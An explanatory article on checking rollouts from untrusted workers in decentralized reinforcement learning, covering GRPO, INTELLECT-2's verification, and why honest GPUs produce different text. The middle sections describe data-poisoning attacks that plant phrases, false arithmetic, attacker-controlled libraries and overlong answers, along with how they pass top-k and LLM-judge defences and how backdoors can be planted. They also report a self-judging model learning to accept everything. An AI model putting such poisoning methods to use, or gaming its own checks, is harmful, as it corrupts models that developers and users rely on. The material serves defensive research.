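# Verifying Reinforcement-Learning Rollouts from Untrusted Inference Workers

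## How does decentralized reinforcement learning use machines it does not control?

Decentralized reinforcement learning trains a language model using computers that belong to many different people. Machines across the internet generate text with copies of the model, and a central cluster run by the organizers adjusts the model according to how good that text is. A well-documented case is INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model) that the company Prime Intellect released in May 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe its training as the first globally distributed reinforcement-learning run at that size. Anyone with suitable graphics cards could contribute.

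The organizers of such a run train the model on data from contributors they cannot identify, produced on machines they cannot inspect. Some contributors may skip part of the required computation to save computing time, and others may want to change what the model learns. Whether the organizers can detect either depends on how a language model produces text and how training uses that text.

### Tokens, sampling and checkable rewards

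A language model operates on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

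A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first token has an 88% chance of being picked. At 0.5 its chance rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. Whoever runs the software sets the temperature, so they can change these chances without changing the weights.

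Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over next tokens, and shifts that distribution toward text that earned a high reward. In mathematics and programming, a short script can compute the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The script extracts the final number from the completion, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, without checking the reasoning. For a coding problem, the script runs the model's function against unit tests. A completion together with its reward is called a rollout.

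INTELLECT-2 trained on 285,000 such tasks, of which 259,000 were mathematics problems and the rest Python challenges. A program that failed any of its unit tests received no reward, because Jaghouar and colleagues wanted to discourage solutions that memorize public test cases. They also put a target length into each prompt and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token the completion was over or under that target, so a correct answer 1,000 tokens too long scored 0.7.

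### GRPO, with one group worked by hand

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since every completion earns it on an easy problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, therefore has the policy answer each prompt several times and grades the answers against one another. If a group of $G$ completions has rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of completion $i$ is

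$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Take four completions, of which only the first is correct, and leave the length penalty aside. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. For the standard deviation, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out the version that divides by the group size: the squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, their average is 0.1875, and the square root is 0.433. So the correct completion has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by $G-1$ instead gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

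A correct answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. INTELLECT-2 used groups of 16, in which a single correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. INTELLECT-2 discarded these groups and kept generating until it had a full batch of usable ones.

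The trainer then changes the weights so as to raise the following quantity (the loss is the same thing with a minus sign):

$$J = \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the length of completion $i$ in tokens, and $r_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current weights give to token $t$ divided by the probability that the old weights gave it. Clipping $r_{i,t}$ gives $c_{i,t}$, with any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ moved to the nearer limit. In the original algorithm, the old weights are those that generated the text, but INTELLECT-2 uses the trainer's weights at the start of the training step. The trainer computes both probabilities itself because Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from the generation software numerically unstable.

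At the start the ratio is 1, and the update pushes each token's probability up or down in proportion to the advantage. The clip limits this change. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, as in INTELLECT-2, a token in the correct completion of the example adds nothing more to $J$ once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong one adds nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. But the clip doesn't limit the term for a token in a wrong completion if its probability rises. If the token becomes 100 times more probable, its term is −58, and the update is huge. Jaghouar and colleagues traced training crashes to such terms and capped the ratio at 4 for negative advantages, which reduces the term in this example to −2.3. Their version also averages over all tokens rather than completion by completion, and adds two small terms that limit drift and keep the output varied.

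All tokens in a completion share one advantage. The trainer does not score each line of a proof separately, so a correct final answer makes everything before it more likely, including any digressions. The policy therefore learns from the text in the file and the number attached to it, both of which come from the worker.

### Why generation suits remote machines

Most ways of spreading training over many computers work poorly over slow home internet connections, because the machines must repeatedly exchange corrections for every weight in the model. When generating rollouts, each worker can answer its prompts without communicating with the others. It sends back text, and at about four characters a token, a 10,000-token answer is some 40 kilobytes. The downloads to workers are much larger, since each new set of INTELLECT-2's weights was 62 gigabytes.

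Generation also needs less memory than training, which has to store corrections and running averages for every weight as well as the weights. According to *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's launch post for the run, a machine with four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, was enough to take part.

Over its two main experiments, INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute on inference (running the model to produce text) as on training. Discarding the groups with equal rewards raises that ratio, because the workers have to generate replacements. Jaghouar and colleagues expect it to keep rising as models attempt harder problems, where most attempts fail and only a few provide any training signal.

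Some decentralized schemes have no centre. *Sharing is Caring* (Wright, 2025) describes a network by the company Gensyn in which each node trains its own model and also uses rollouts from other nodes, whose models need not match. In INTELLECT-2, by contrast, all rollouts feed a single policy, and GRPO assumes that this policy, or a very recent version of it, produced them.

### Workers, validators and trainer

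INTELLECT-2 divides the work among three kinds of machine. Inference workers, which belong to strangers, generate rollouts, and validators check them. The trainer, a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), turns accepted rollouts into weight updates. Prime Intellect trusted the validators and the trainer and also ran a central coordinating service, so only rollout generation is decentralized.

Before workers generate rollouts, the trainer publishes a new checkpoint, the model's weights after a training step. Relay servers send it to each worker in pieces. The worker reassembles them and computes a checksum, a short number that changes if any bit of the file does, to check that it has the right weights, since a corrupted download could get an honest worker penalized. It then asks a server which training step still lacks rollouts. A fixed rule uses the worker's address and the step to select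 the problems, so the worker cannot pick easy ones.

The worker generates its completions with vLLM, a widely used inference program, in bfloat16, a two-byte number format. During generation, it also records short fingerprints of the model's internal state using a method called TOPLOC. It then scores each completion on its own machine by running the answer checker and, for coding problems, executing the generated program in a sandbox. Finally, it uploads a file containing the text, fingerprints, rewards and advantages.

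The upload triggers a shared-ledger entry that alerts the validators. If the file fails their checks, they reject it, and the worker loses its stake or earnings (a penalty called slashing) and is expelled from the pool. If the file passes, the trainer reads it along with others until it has 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts. The trainer then makes eight updates, each on 512 rollouts, and publishes the next checkpoint. Meanwhile, the workers keep generating with older weights, so the rollouts always lag the policy by a couple of steps.

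### Prefill and decode

Validators are useful only if checking text takes much less computation than generating it. Otherwise, the trusted cluster might as well generate the text itself. Checking takes less computation because of how language models run on GPUs.

At each token position, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and refines it through a stack of layers. The hidden state from the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token and depends only on the tokens up to that position. If the whole text already exists, a GPU can therefore compute the hidden states at all positions together in one forward pass, called prefill. Generating new text, called decode, takes one pass per token, because the software must use the hidden state at position 500 to draw token 501 before the model can compute the hidden state at position 501.

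Prefill and decoding require roughly the same arithmetic per token, but decoding moves far more data per token between the GPU's main memory and its processing units. Every pass reads all the weights from memory, about 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, and *DistServe* (2024) notes that a decode step for a single token moves about as much data as an entire prefill. A 10,000-token answer takes about 10,000 such passes, and the processing units spend most of that time waiting for data. In prefill, one pass processes thousands of tokens, so arithmetic becomes the limit. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens are enough to keep an A100, a data-centre GPU, nearly fully busy.

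*SARATHI* (2023) found that another 13-billion-parameter model took up to 200 times as long to decode a token as to prefill one when the GPU processed one text at a time. Operators normally decode many texts together so that they share each read of the model's weights from memory, which narrows the gap but does not close it. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues reported that validation was up to 100 times faster than generation. Long answers increase validation's speed advantage because reasoning models spend the vast majority of their running time decoding, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

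A validator with its own copy of the weights can run one prefill over the prompt and finished completion to obtain the claimed model's hidden states for that text. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the validator compares these hidden states with the fingerprints that the worker recorded during decode. The same pass also gives the probability that the claimed model assigns to each token in the completion, but it does not reproduce the worker's random draws.

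### What a worker asserts by submitting a rollout

A completion is a string of tokens, and much of what the trainer assumes about it is invisible in the string. By uploading the file, the worker in effect asserts six things:

1. This prompt. The completion answers the assigned problem, with no extra instruction that the worker slipped in beforehand and left out of the file.
2. This model. The policy itself produced the tokens, as opposed to a smaller, pruned or separately fine-tuned model.
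3. This version. The weights were those of the checkpoint for the step in question. Staying on an old one would save a 62-gigabyte download.
4. This precision. The worker ran the model in the agreed number format. An 8-bit format halves the memory that the weights take up, and slightly changes the probabilities.
5. Honest sampling. Each token came from a random draw at the agreed temperature, and the text stops where the model's own end marker or the length limit stopped it.
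6. This reward. The number beside the text is the one that the agreed checker returns for it, although the checker ran on the worker's machine.

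## What can a dishonest worker falsify, and how far can it change the policy?

A worker can lie about any of these six points, and which ones it lies about depends largely on its motive. Some workers want credit for computation they didn't do and damage the policy only by accident. Others want to change how the finished model behaves, and may do all the required computation and more.

### Workers that save compute

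A worker that earns the same for a rollout however it produced the text can increase its profit by skipping computation. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which deals with companies that sell access to language models, describes an economically rational adversary of this kind, which swaps in a compressed or cheaper model to cut costs and tries to avoid detection. A more careful adversary recognizes known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

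Jaghouar and colleagues expected several such shortcuts in INTELLECT-2. A worker could run a smaller model, or a quantized copy of the correct one, which stores numbers at lower precision. It could also cut long completions short to save computation, or pick problems that were easy or that it had already completed.

Quantizing the model makes generation moderately faster. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of up to 33% for a 32-billion-parameter model in FP8, an 8-bit format, over bfloat16. Generating rollouts in FP8 and training in bfloat16 can harm the policy, even though an FP8 model usually answers questions about as well as the original. In the paper's experiments, the harm grew with the length of the completions. Below 4,000 tokens, training went as well as when both steps used bfloat16. At 8,000 tokens it fell behind, and at 16,000 the model's accuracy collapsed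 after 20 training steps. FP8 rollouts did not harm a model that was already good at its task, but they held back a weaker model that still had to learn it. Xi and colleagues suspect that small numerical differences add up from token to token, until the text is no longer what the policy would have written.

In those experiments every rollout came from the quantized model, whereas a few cheating workers would supply only a fraction of the data. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico et al.) gives some reason to expect a milder effect from a mixture. In a test of Gensyn's network, eight small models trained on their own rollouts and on one another's. When half the rollouts came from other models, the total reward over the run was 94% higher than without sharing. When three quarters did, it was 68% higher, but performance swung up and down during training. Text from a somewhat different model can therefore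 help, at least when the other models are honest and don't supply too much of it.

Organizers who quantize their own rollouts openly can partly correct for the difference. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's term in the update by a weight of the form

$$w = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{trainer}}}{p_{\text{worker}}},\ C\right),$$

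where the two probabilities are those that the trainer's and the worker's copies of the model give to the token, and $C$ is a cap. If the trainer's copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the worker's copy gave it 0.4, the token came up twice as often as it should have, so it counts half. Even in an honest system this has limits: according to *QUADS* (2026), the correction alone is insufficient for 4-bit formats.

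The correction fails when a worker cheats secretly, because the trainer needs the worker's true probabilities and the worker has no reason to report them. INTELLECT-2's trainer uses only its own probabilities and treats all text it accepts as if the policy had generated it.

If a worker cuts a completion off before its answer, the completion earns no reward, and the update makes its reasoning less likely even if that reasoning was correct so far. A worker saves the most compute by cutting the longest completions, so the policy would gradually learn to avoid long reasoning. If a worker recycled old answers, GRPO would repeatedly reinforce one old solution instead of comparing fresh attempts, and the policy's outputs would become less varied.

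### Workers that want to change the policy

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), from Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel, studies the other adversary. Its attacker can aim for any departure from the model's expected safe behaviour that doesn't lower the model's score on the reward function. If an attack did lower the score, training would remove the new behaviour.

The two adversaries break different assertions:

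| The worker asserts | A worker that saves compute | A worker that wants to change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt | Picks easy problems or reuses finished ones | May add a hidden instruction or pick problems that suit its aim |
| This model | Runs a smaller model | May take the text from any source, including a person |
| This version | Keeps old weights | Has no need to lie |
| This precision | Runs a coarser number format | Has no need to lie |
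| Honest sampling | Stops completions early | Writes, edits or hand-picks the text |
| This reward | May claim success on an unsolved problem | Has no need to lie if the answer is correct |

An attacker can download the current weights, run them at full precision and report a reward that any checker would confirm. It only has to lie about how it obtained the text. Comparing hidden states may not expose this lie, because the attacker can run the genuine model over text from another source (the prefill–decode split).

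An attacker can generate many completions with the real policy and submit only the ones that suit its aims. Each is a genuine sample, but together they no longer represent what the policy usually writes. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) considers a related case, in which a worker sees the results for a whole group of completions and then withholds the group. Its protocol fixes the random draws in advance, replaces any token that doesn't follow from them, and doesn't pay the worker for that token. Refusing payment removes the reason to cheat for a worker who wants to save money, but it deters an attacker much less. The protocol also has no general guarantee of detecting a forger who keeps the deviations small.

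### How unwanted text rides on a correct answer

GRPO is vulnerable to this attacker because it gives every token in a completion the same advantage. Suppose a group has 12 completions of one problem. The attacker supplied three, each with the correct answer and an odd phrase somewhere in the reasoning. Honest workers supplied the other nine, of which three are correct. Six rewards are then 1 and six are 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct completion has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, and each wrong one has −1.

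The trainer now raises the probability of every token in the six correct completions, three of which contain the phrase. No wrong completion contains it, so the update never lowers its probability. Ordinary words appear in both correct and wrong completions, so the increases and decreases in their probability largely cancel. The update does not distinguish the phrase from the step that solved the problem.

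A training update also raises the score of a rare word more than that of a common one. At a temperature of 1, and before any clipping, it raises the score of a token with advantage $A$ and current probability $p$ in proportion to $A(1-p)$. With an advantage of 1, that is 0.999 for a word with probability 0.001 and 0.05 for a word with probability 0.95, or about 20 times as much for the rare word. The trainer does not discount the rare word for being improbable, because it treats the text as the policy's own. Amico and colleagues describe the same practice in Gensyn's network, where each node computes token probabilities as if its own model had written the text, however unlikely that is.

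After enough such updates, honest workers start to produce the phrase too, since they run the updated policy. Once every completion in a group contains it, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero, so training has little or no net effect on the phrase's probability and the phrase stays.

How much an attacker achieves with three completions depends on the other nine. If a share $x$ of the whole group is correct, each correct completion has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$, which gives:

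| Correct honest completions (of 9) | Advantage of each poisoned completion | Poisoned share of all correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 3 of 11 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 of 12, with no effect |

Poisoning therefore works best on problems the policy mostly fails, which are also the problems it has most to learn from. Blagoev and colleagues reach the same conclusion with simulated honest rewards, finding that the attacker needs more poisoned completions as the honest models improve.

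An attacker that writes the whole group doesn't depend on anyone else's answers. It can make its poisoned completions stand out by surrounding them with failures. If a share $x$ of the group is poisoned and correct and the rest is wrong, the poisoned completions have a combined weight of

$$x\sqrt{\frac{1-x}{x}} = \sqrt{x(1-x)}.$$

This value is largest, 0.5, when half the group is poisoned, but it is still 0.4 when one fifth is poisoned. Blagoev and colleagues predicted from this curve that poisoning one fifth of the group would be enough for a successful attack.

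### What the attacks achieved

Blagoev and colleagues tested this in a small network without a central trainer. Four nodes each trained their own copy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and shared their completions with the others. One node was malicious and supplied 25% of the completions. Each honest node scored the incoming completions itself against the known answers, so the attacker couldn't lie about rewards. An iteration covered 32 prompts with 12 completions each, followed by one update. The runs lasted 100 iterations, and the team repeated each one five times with different random seeds.

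In their horizontal arrangement, all nodes answer the same prompts, and the attacker writes three of the 12 completions in each group. In their vertical arrangement, each node chooses its own prompts and writes all 12 completions for each. INTELLECT-2 falls between the two. Each worker evidently writes whole groups, because it uploads advantages, which depend on the rewards of a whole group, but a fixed rule determines which problems it answers.

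The attacks had four goals. The results here are for honest nodes without any defence:

| Goal | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase into the reasoning | Horizontal | Nearly 100% of completions within about 40 iterations |
| Make the model calculate that 2 and 2 make 5 | Vertical | About 90% |
| Make programs use a code library that the attacker could own | Horizontal | Over 50% |
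| Make answers needlessly long | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

Blagoev and colleagues chose the phrase "All hail to the thief" because it was harmless and improbable. In the first 15 iterations, honest models often wrote versions of it that were a word or two off. Honest models also learned a nonsense phrase that the attacker put into every sentence.

The false arithmetic got past the answer checker because the attacker's solutions contained the wrong equation but continued with the right value, so their final answers were correct. The honest models learned the wrong equation but did not learn to switch back to the right value. In one example, a model added 2 and 2 rides to get 5, multiplied by six tickets a ride and got a total that was six tickets too high. The honest models' accuracy fell significantly on new questions that required adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The 90% figure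 understates the damage because Blagoev and colleagues counted only answers of exactly 5, and the models sometimes wrote that 2 + 2 = 3.

The coding result has a different explanation. The library offered only four basic operations, and the models could often solve a problem without them. Some programs failed because they called functions the library didn't have. The library in the experiment was harmless, but the owner of such a library could change its contents after people had started using the model. This attack was also the most visible during training because it significantly lowered the honest models' rewards. The phrase lowered them only slightly, so someone watching the reward curve could easily miss it.

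The attacker supplied 96 of the 384 completions in each iteration. Over 40 iterations, that makes 3,840 poisoned completions, fewer than the 4,096 rollouts in a single INTELLECT-2 training step.

Blagoev and colleagues then reduced the attacker's share. In the horizontal arrangement, the phrase attack failed once the share became very small. In the vertical arrangement, the arithmetic attack remained almost as successful, since the attacker still controlled every completion for its own prompts. A limit on each worker's contribution would therefore protect a run much better if it applied within each group. However, if groups are split between workers, the organizers have to collect completions from several machines before they can compute any advantages.

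When Blagoev and colleagues withheld the answer keys, the two attacks they tested, phrase and length, worked about as well as before. The attacker instead estimated each correct answer from the most common result among several attempts. These estimates should become more accurate as training improves the policy.

They also tried a penalty on drifting from the original model, which many GRPO runs include in the update. At both strengths they tested, it gave minimal protection and made honest learning worse. The penalty applies to every change in the policy, including changes the organizers want.

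### Two defences and the attacks that passed them

The first defence in *Hail to the Thief* checks whether the policy could have generated each token. An honest node runs the incoming completion through its own copy of the model in a single forward pass. It rejects the completion if any token is outside the 50 most probable ones at its position, because the agreed sampling settings allow only those 50. The check needs all nodes to have the same weights, as they should in a run with a single policy.

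This check stopped the phrase and the code library but not the false arithmetic, since "5" is apparently among the 50 most probable tokens after "2 + 2 =" even for an unpoisoned model. *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's own summary of the work, reports that the check detected roughly 20% of the arithmetic poison. Each successful update also raises the probability of "5", which makes the attack harder to detect. The check had no effect on the length attack, because the attacker dishonestly selected among completions that the trained model itself had generated, so every token was plausible. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that bit-exact replay of the generation, with known random seeds, could close this gap.

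The second defence uses another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to check each completion for wrong steps and irrelevant content. If the judge rejects a completion, the reward becomes 0. The completion stays in the group, so its tokens get a negative advantage whenever another completion has earned a reward. Against this defence, the phrase and library attacks failed completely. The arithmetic attack succeeded until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned the equation. The length attack succeeded again, because its long answers were correct and on topic.

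To see how often the judge was wrong, Blagoev and colleagues gave several versions of it poisoned completions and good solutions from the dataset. The table has the share that each version accepted:

| Judge | False arithmetic | Inserted phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, verdict without written reasoning | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
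| 32 billion parameters | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge used in the training runs, which wrote out its reasoning, rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions. In GRPO, a correct solution with a reward of 0 counts as a failure, so the policy learns to avoid it. The largest judge accepted nearly all honest solutions but also more than a third of the completions with the phrase. It often failed to flag the phrase as irrelevant, and Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore additions around it.

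The evidence on code is less settled than the paper's result suggests. Gensyn reports in its summary that the judge didn't work on coding tasks because code was too hard to assess. Letting the model in training judge the completions itself also failed. It learned to accept everything because it was rewarded for good answers but not for judging accurately.

To prevent the one attack that passed both defences, Blagoev and colleagues recommend limiting answer length separately for each task. INTELLECT-2's length penalty works similarly. A correct answer 2,000 tokens too long would score only 0.4, so it would be a poor way to deliver this attack. However, the penalty covers only length, and the organizers had to anticipate the problem to include it. Gensyn's summary proposes rewards for individual tokens as a more general solution, but Blagoev and colleagues consider an ideal version impractical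 because judging a solution token by token would require a model that already performs well.

### How far the results carry over

The main experiments used small models, easy problems and completions of at most 1,024 tokens (prompt included). Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion parameters, where success exceeded 50% after 20 iterations. Most attacks took longer to succeed than on the smaller models, which is consistent with how the advantage is calculated, because a more capable policy dilutes the effect of poisoned completions. The library attack did no better than before, and the length attack did much better. These models were less than a tenth of INTELLECT-2's size.

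The training settings in these experiments may also have made the attacks look faster than they would be elsewhere. Training made only one update per batch of completions, so GRPO's clip never took effect. INTELLECT-2 makes eight updates per batch, so its 20% limit on increases in a token's probability does apply. If that limit held exactly, a word with a probability of one in a million would need about 72 training steps to reach one half, but a single update can raise a token's probability past the limit before the clip takes effect. Clipping should still slow the spread of improbable phrases much more than that of false statements to which the policy already gives a reasonable probability.

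Blagoev and colleagues published their paper in a conference volume in July 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated their poisoned-rollout experiment on a much larger model, or in a run where workers generate with older weights. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats ordinary, centralized GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data because GRPO uses no outside preference labels. The paper assumes a trusted compute provider, so it leaves out the decentralized case.

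*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that larger models can pick up hidden behaviour from GRPO by another route. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used about 200 poisoned prompts, around 2% of the training data. After mathematics training, the 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in 64% of triggered tests, compared with 11% for a cleanly trained model, and its ordinary performance hardly changed. The training used a clip of 20% and a learning rate one twentieth of that in *Hail to the Thief*, so cautious settings don't rule out this kind of attack. But the attacker must control the prompts, which INTELLECT-2's workers don't choose, and the policy wrote the harmful text itself.

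Research on agents, models that act over many steps with tools, also concerns somewhat different attackers. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) removed a model's safety training for as little as $20 through a commercial reinforcement-learning service. Their attacker is a customer who supplies a harmful environment and controls the reward. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer parallel from Boisvert and colleagues, who planted a backdoor by tampering with a tiny fraction of the recorded agent episodes. The agent also got better at its task, so evaluators could mistake the attack for successful training. However, the agent was fine-tuned on a fixed collection of episodes, with no group of competing completions to dilute the effect of the poisoned ones.

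None of the attacks in *Hail to the Thief* tried to get around a defence, but Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could, for instance by adding text that manipulates the judge. Other research on model-written training data suggests that the poison may not be visible in the text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how a model passed on its preference for owls to a second model through data unrelated to owls, even after researchers had filtered it. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. A dishonest worker in a decentralized run could easily meet that condition, because every worker receives a copy of the policy and could fine-tune it.

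Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, developed a version of this effect that worked regardless of which model had written the data. It survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every sample. Both results come from training on prepared datasets. GRPO might weaken the effect, since it reinforces text only when its reward is above the group's average. If the effect does carry over, a judge that reads completions for suspicious content would find none. Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing data-level defences with methods that examine the model's internals and with audits after training.

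## Why not rerun the work and require an identical result?

A validator that reran each rollout and required its text to match the worker's exactly would reject many honest workers. Even with the same weights, prompt and random numbers, two honest machines running standard inference software can produce different text, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the worker broke the rules.

### Why honest workers get different numbers

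Computers round most numbers, and the bfloat16 format that INTELLECT-2's workers use rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125, and anything in between goes to the nearer of the two. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues give an example with three numbers, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose sum depends on the order of addition:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1: the two small numbers make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125.
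- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the first addition gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. The second gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In FP32, a four-byte format, both orders give the same result here, but with some other numbers the order still changes the result by a much smaller amount. GPUs commonly keep running totals in FP32 even when the model is in bfloat16 (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*). That shrinks the differences but doesn't remove them. If a total lies close to the midpoint between two bfloat16 numbers, a tiny difference determines which one the GPU stores, and later layers then use that number.

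The order of addition depends on kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, points out that a GPU can repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get the same bits each time, and that the kernels in a language model's forward pass don't normally let the order in which threads finish affect the result. The post disputes a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order of addition varies with the scheduling of thousands of parallel threads. If scheduling were the main cause of differences between runs, nobody could replay a run exactly, because nobody could reproduce the timing.

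Thinking Machines Lab identifies the batch size, the number of texts the GPU processes together, as the main cause. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order in which the kernel adds the numbers for the same text. A worker's batch size changes as completions start and finish. The validator doesn't know the worker's batch sizes, but they aren't random in the way thread timing is, so software can control for them.

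Besides batch size, the number of GPUs can affect the result. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of every weight matrix, compute part of each sum and then add the parts together, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the terms are grouped. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this alone changed the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by over 4% on a set of competition problems. Decentralized workers can't easily all use the same number of GPUs. INTELLECT-2's 64 gigabytes of weights just fit on one 80-gigabyte A100, but they have to be split across several 24-gigabyte RTX 3090s.

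Different generations of GPU also use different instructions for matrix multiplication, and a new software version can change the order of additions. Even the validator's use of prefill, which processes the whole text at once, can cause a discrepancy. Some attention kernels, which combine information from earlier tokens, group their sums differently in prefill than in decode, when those tokens are already in memory.

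### How a rounding difference changes the text

Most of these differences are far too small to matter on their own. They matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show such a case, in which a model answered one question under two hardware settings at a temperature of zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token:

| Candidate | First setting | Second setting |
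|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have". From then on the model was continuing two different texts, so even perfect arithmetic would not have made the answers match again.

Sharing random numbers doesn't solve the problem at higher temperatures. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "know" if the number is below that word's probability. A draw of 0.48 gives "know" in the first setting and "have" in the second. Few tokens are this sensitive, but reasoning models write long texts. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 10,000-token completion would still have a 63% chance of diverging somewhere.

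Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured how common this is by running a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems in 12 settings, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point, often early. FP32 reduced this to 2.2% but doubled the memory use and running time. A hybrid that stores weights in bfloat16 and computes in FP32 used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Both of these lower rates might be acceptable for comparing models, but they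 are too high for a system that takes a worker's deposit after a mismatch, because an honest worker submits thousands of rollouts.

### What exact replay requires

To get identical results, the organizers have to fix everything that can change the order of addition. The kernels must be batch-invariant, meaning that they add up each text's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When several GPUs share a model, they must also combine their partial sums in a fixed order. Zhang and colleagues do this with a binary tree of additions that stays the same whether its branches are on one GPU or eight. The worker and the validator also need the same software versions, usually the same GPU model, and the same seed, the number from which the software derives all its random draws.

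When Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of its completions were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, while the deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement. The deterministic version is slower partly because it gives up methods that adapt to the size of the job and partly because its code is less polished. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% after the developers of SGLang, another inference program, integrated the kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole pipeline with minimal overhead.

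*LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. This is a serious objection for a company serving many customers, most of whom don't care about exact bits, but a weaker one for rollout generation, where every request would need determinism anyway. Other proposals keep the standard kernels and control the batch instead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to repeatable shapes, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for requests that must be reproducible.

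The most complete system of this kind is EigenAI, a service that runs models for customers who want to check the results (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, *EigenAI*, 2026). Each request specifies the exact software image, driver version, GPU architecture, sampling settings and seed, and the kernels add numbers in a fixed order. Across 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 data-centre GPUs, every output matched bit for bit. Generation took only about 1.8% longer than with standard kernels, but the speed test used batches of eight, half the size of one INTELLECT-2 group. The batch-size test varied the size by only 20%. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. The scores behind the token probabilities differed by only about one part in ten million, but a bit-for-bit comparison fails just as it would if the worker had run a different model.

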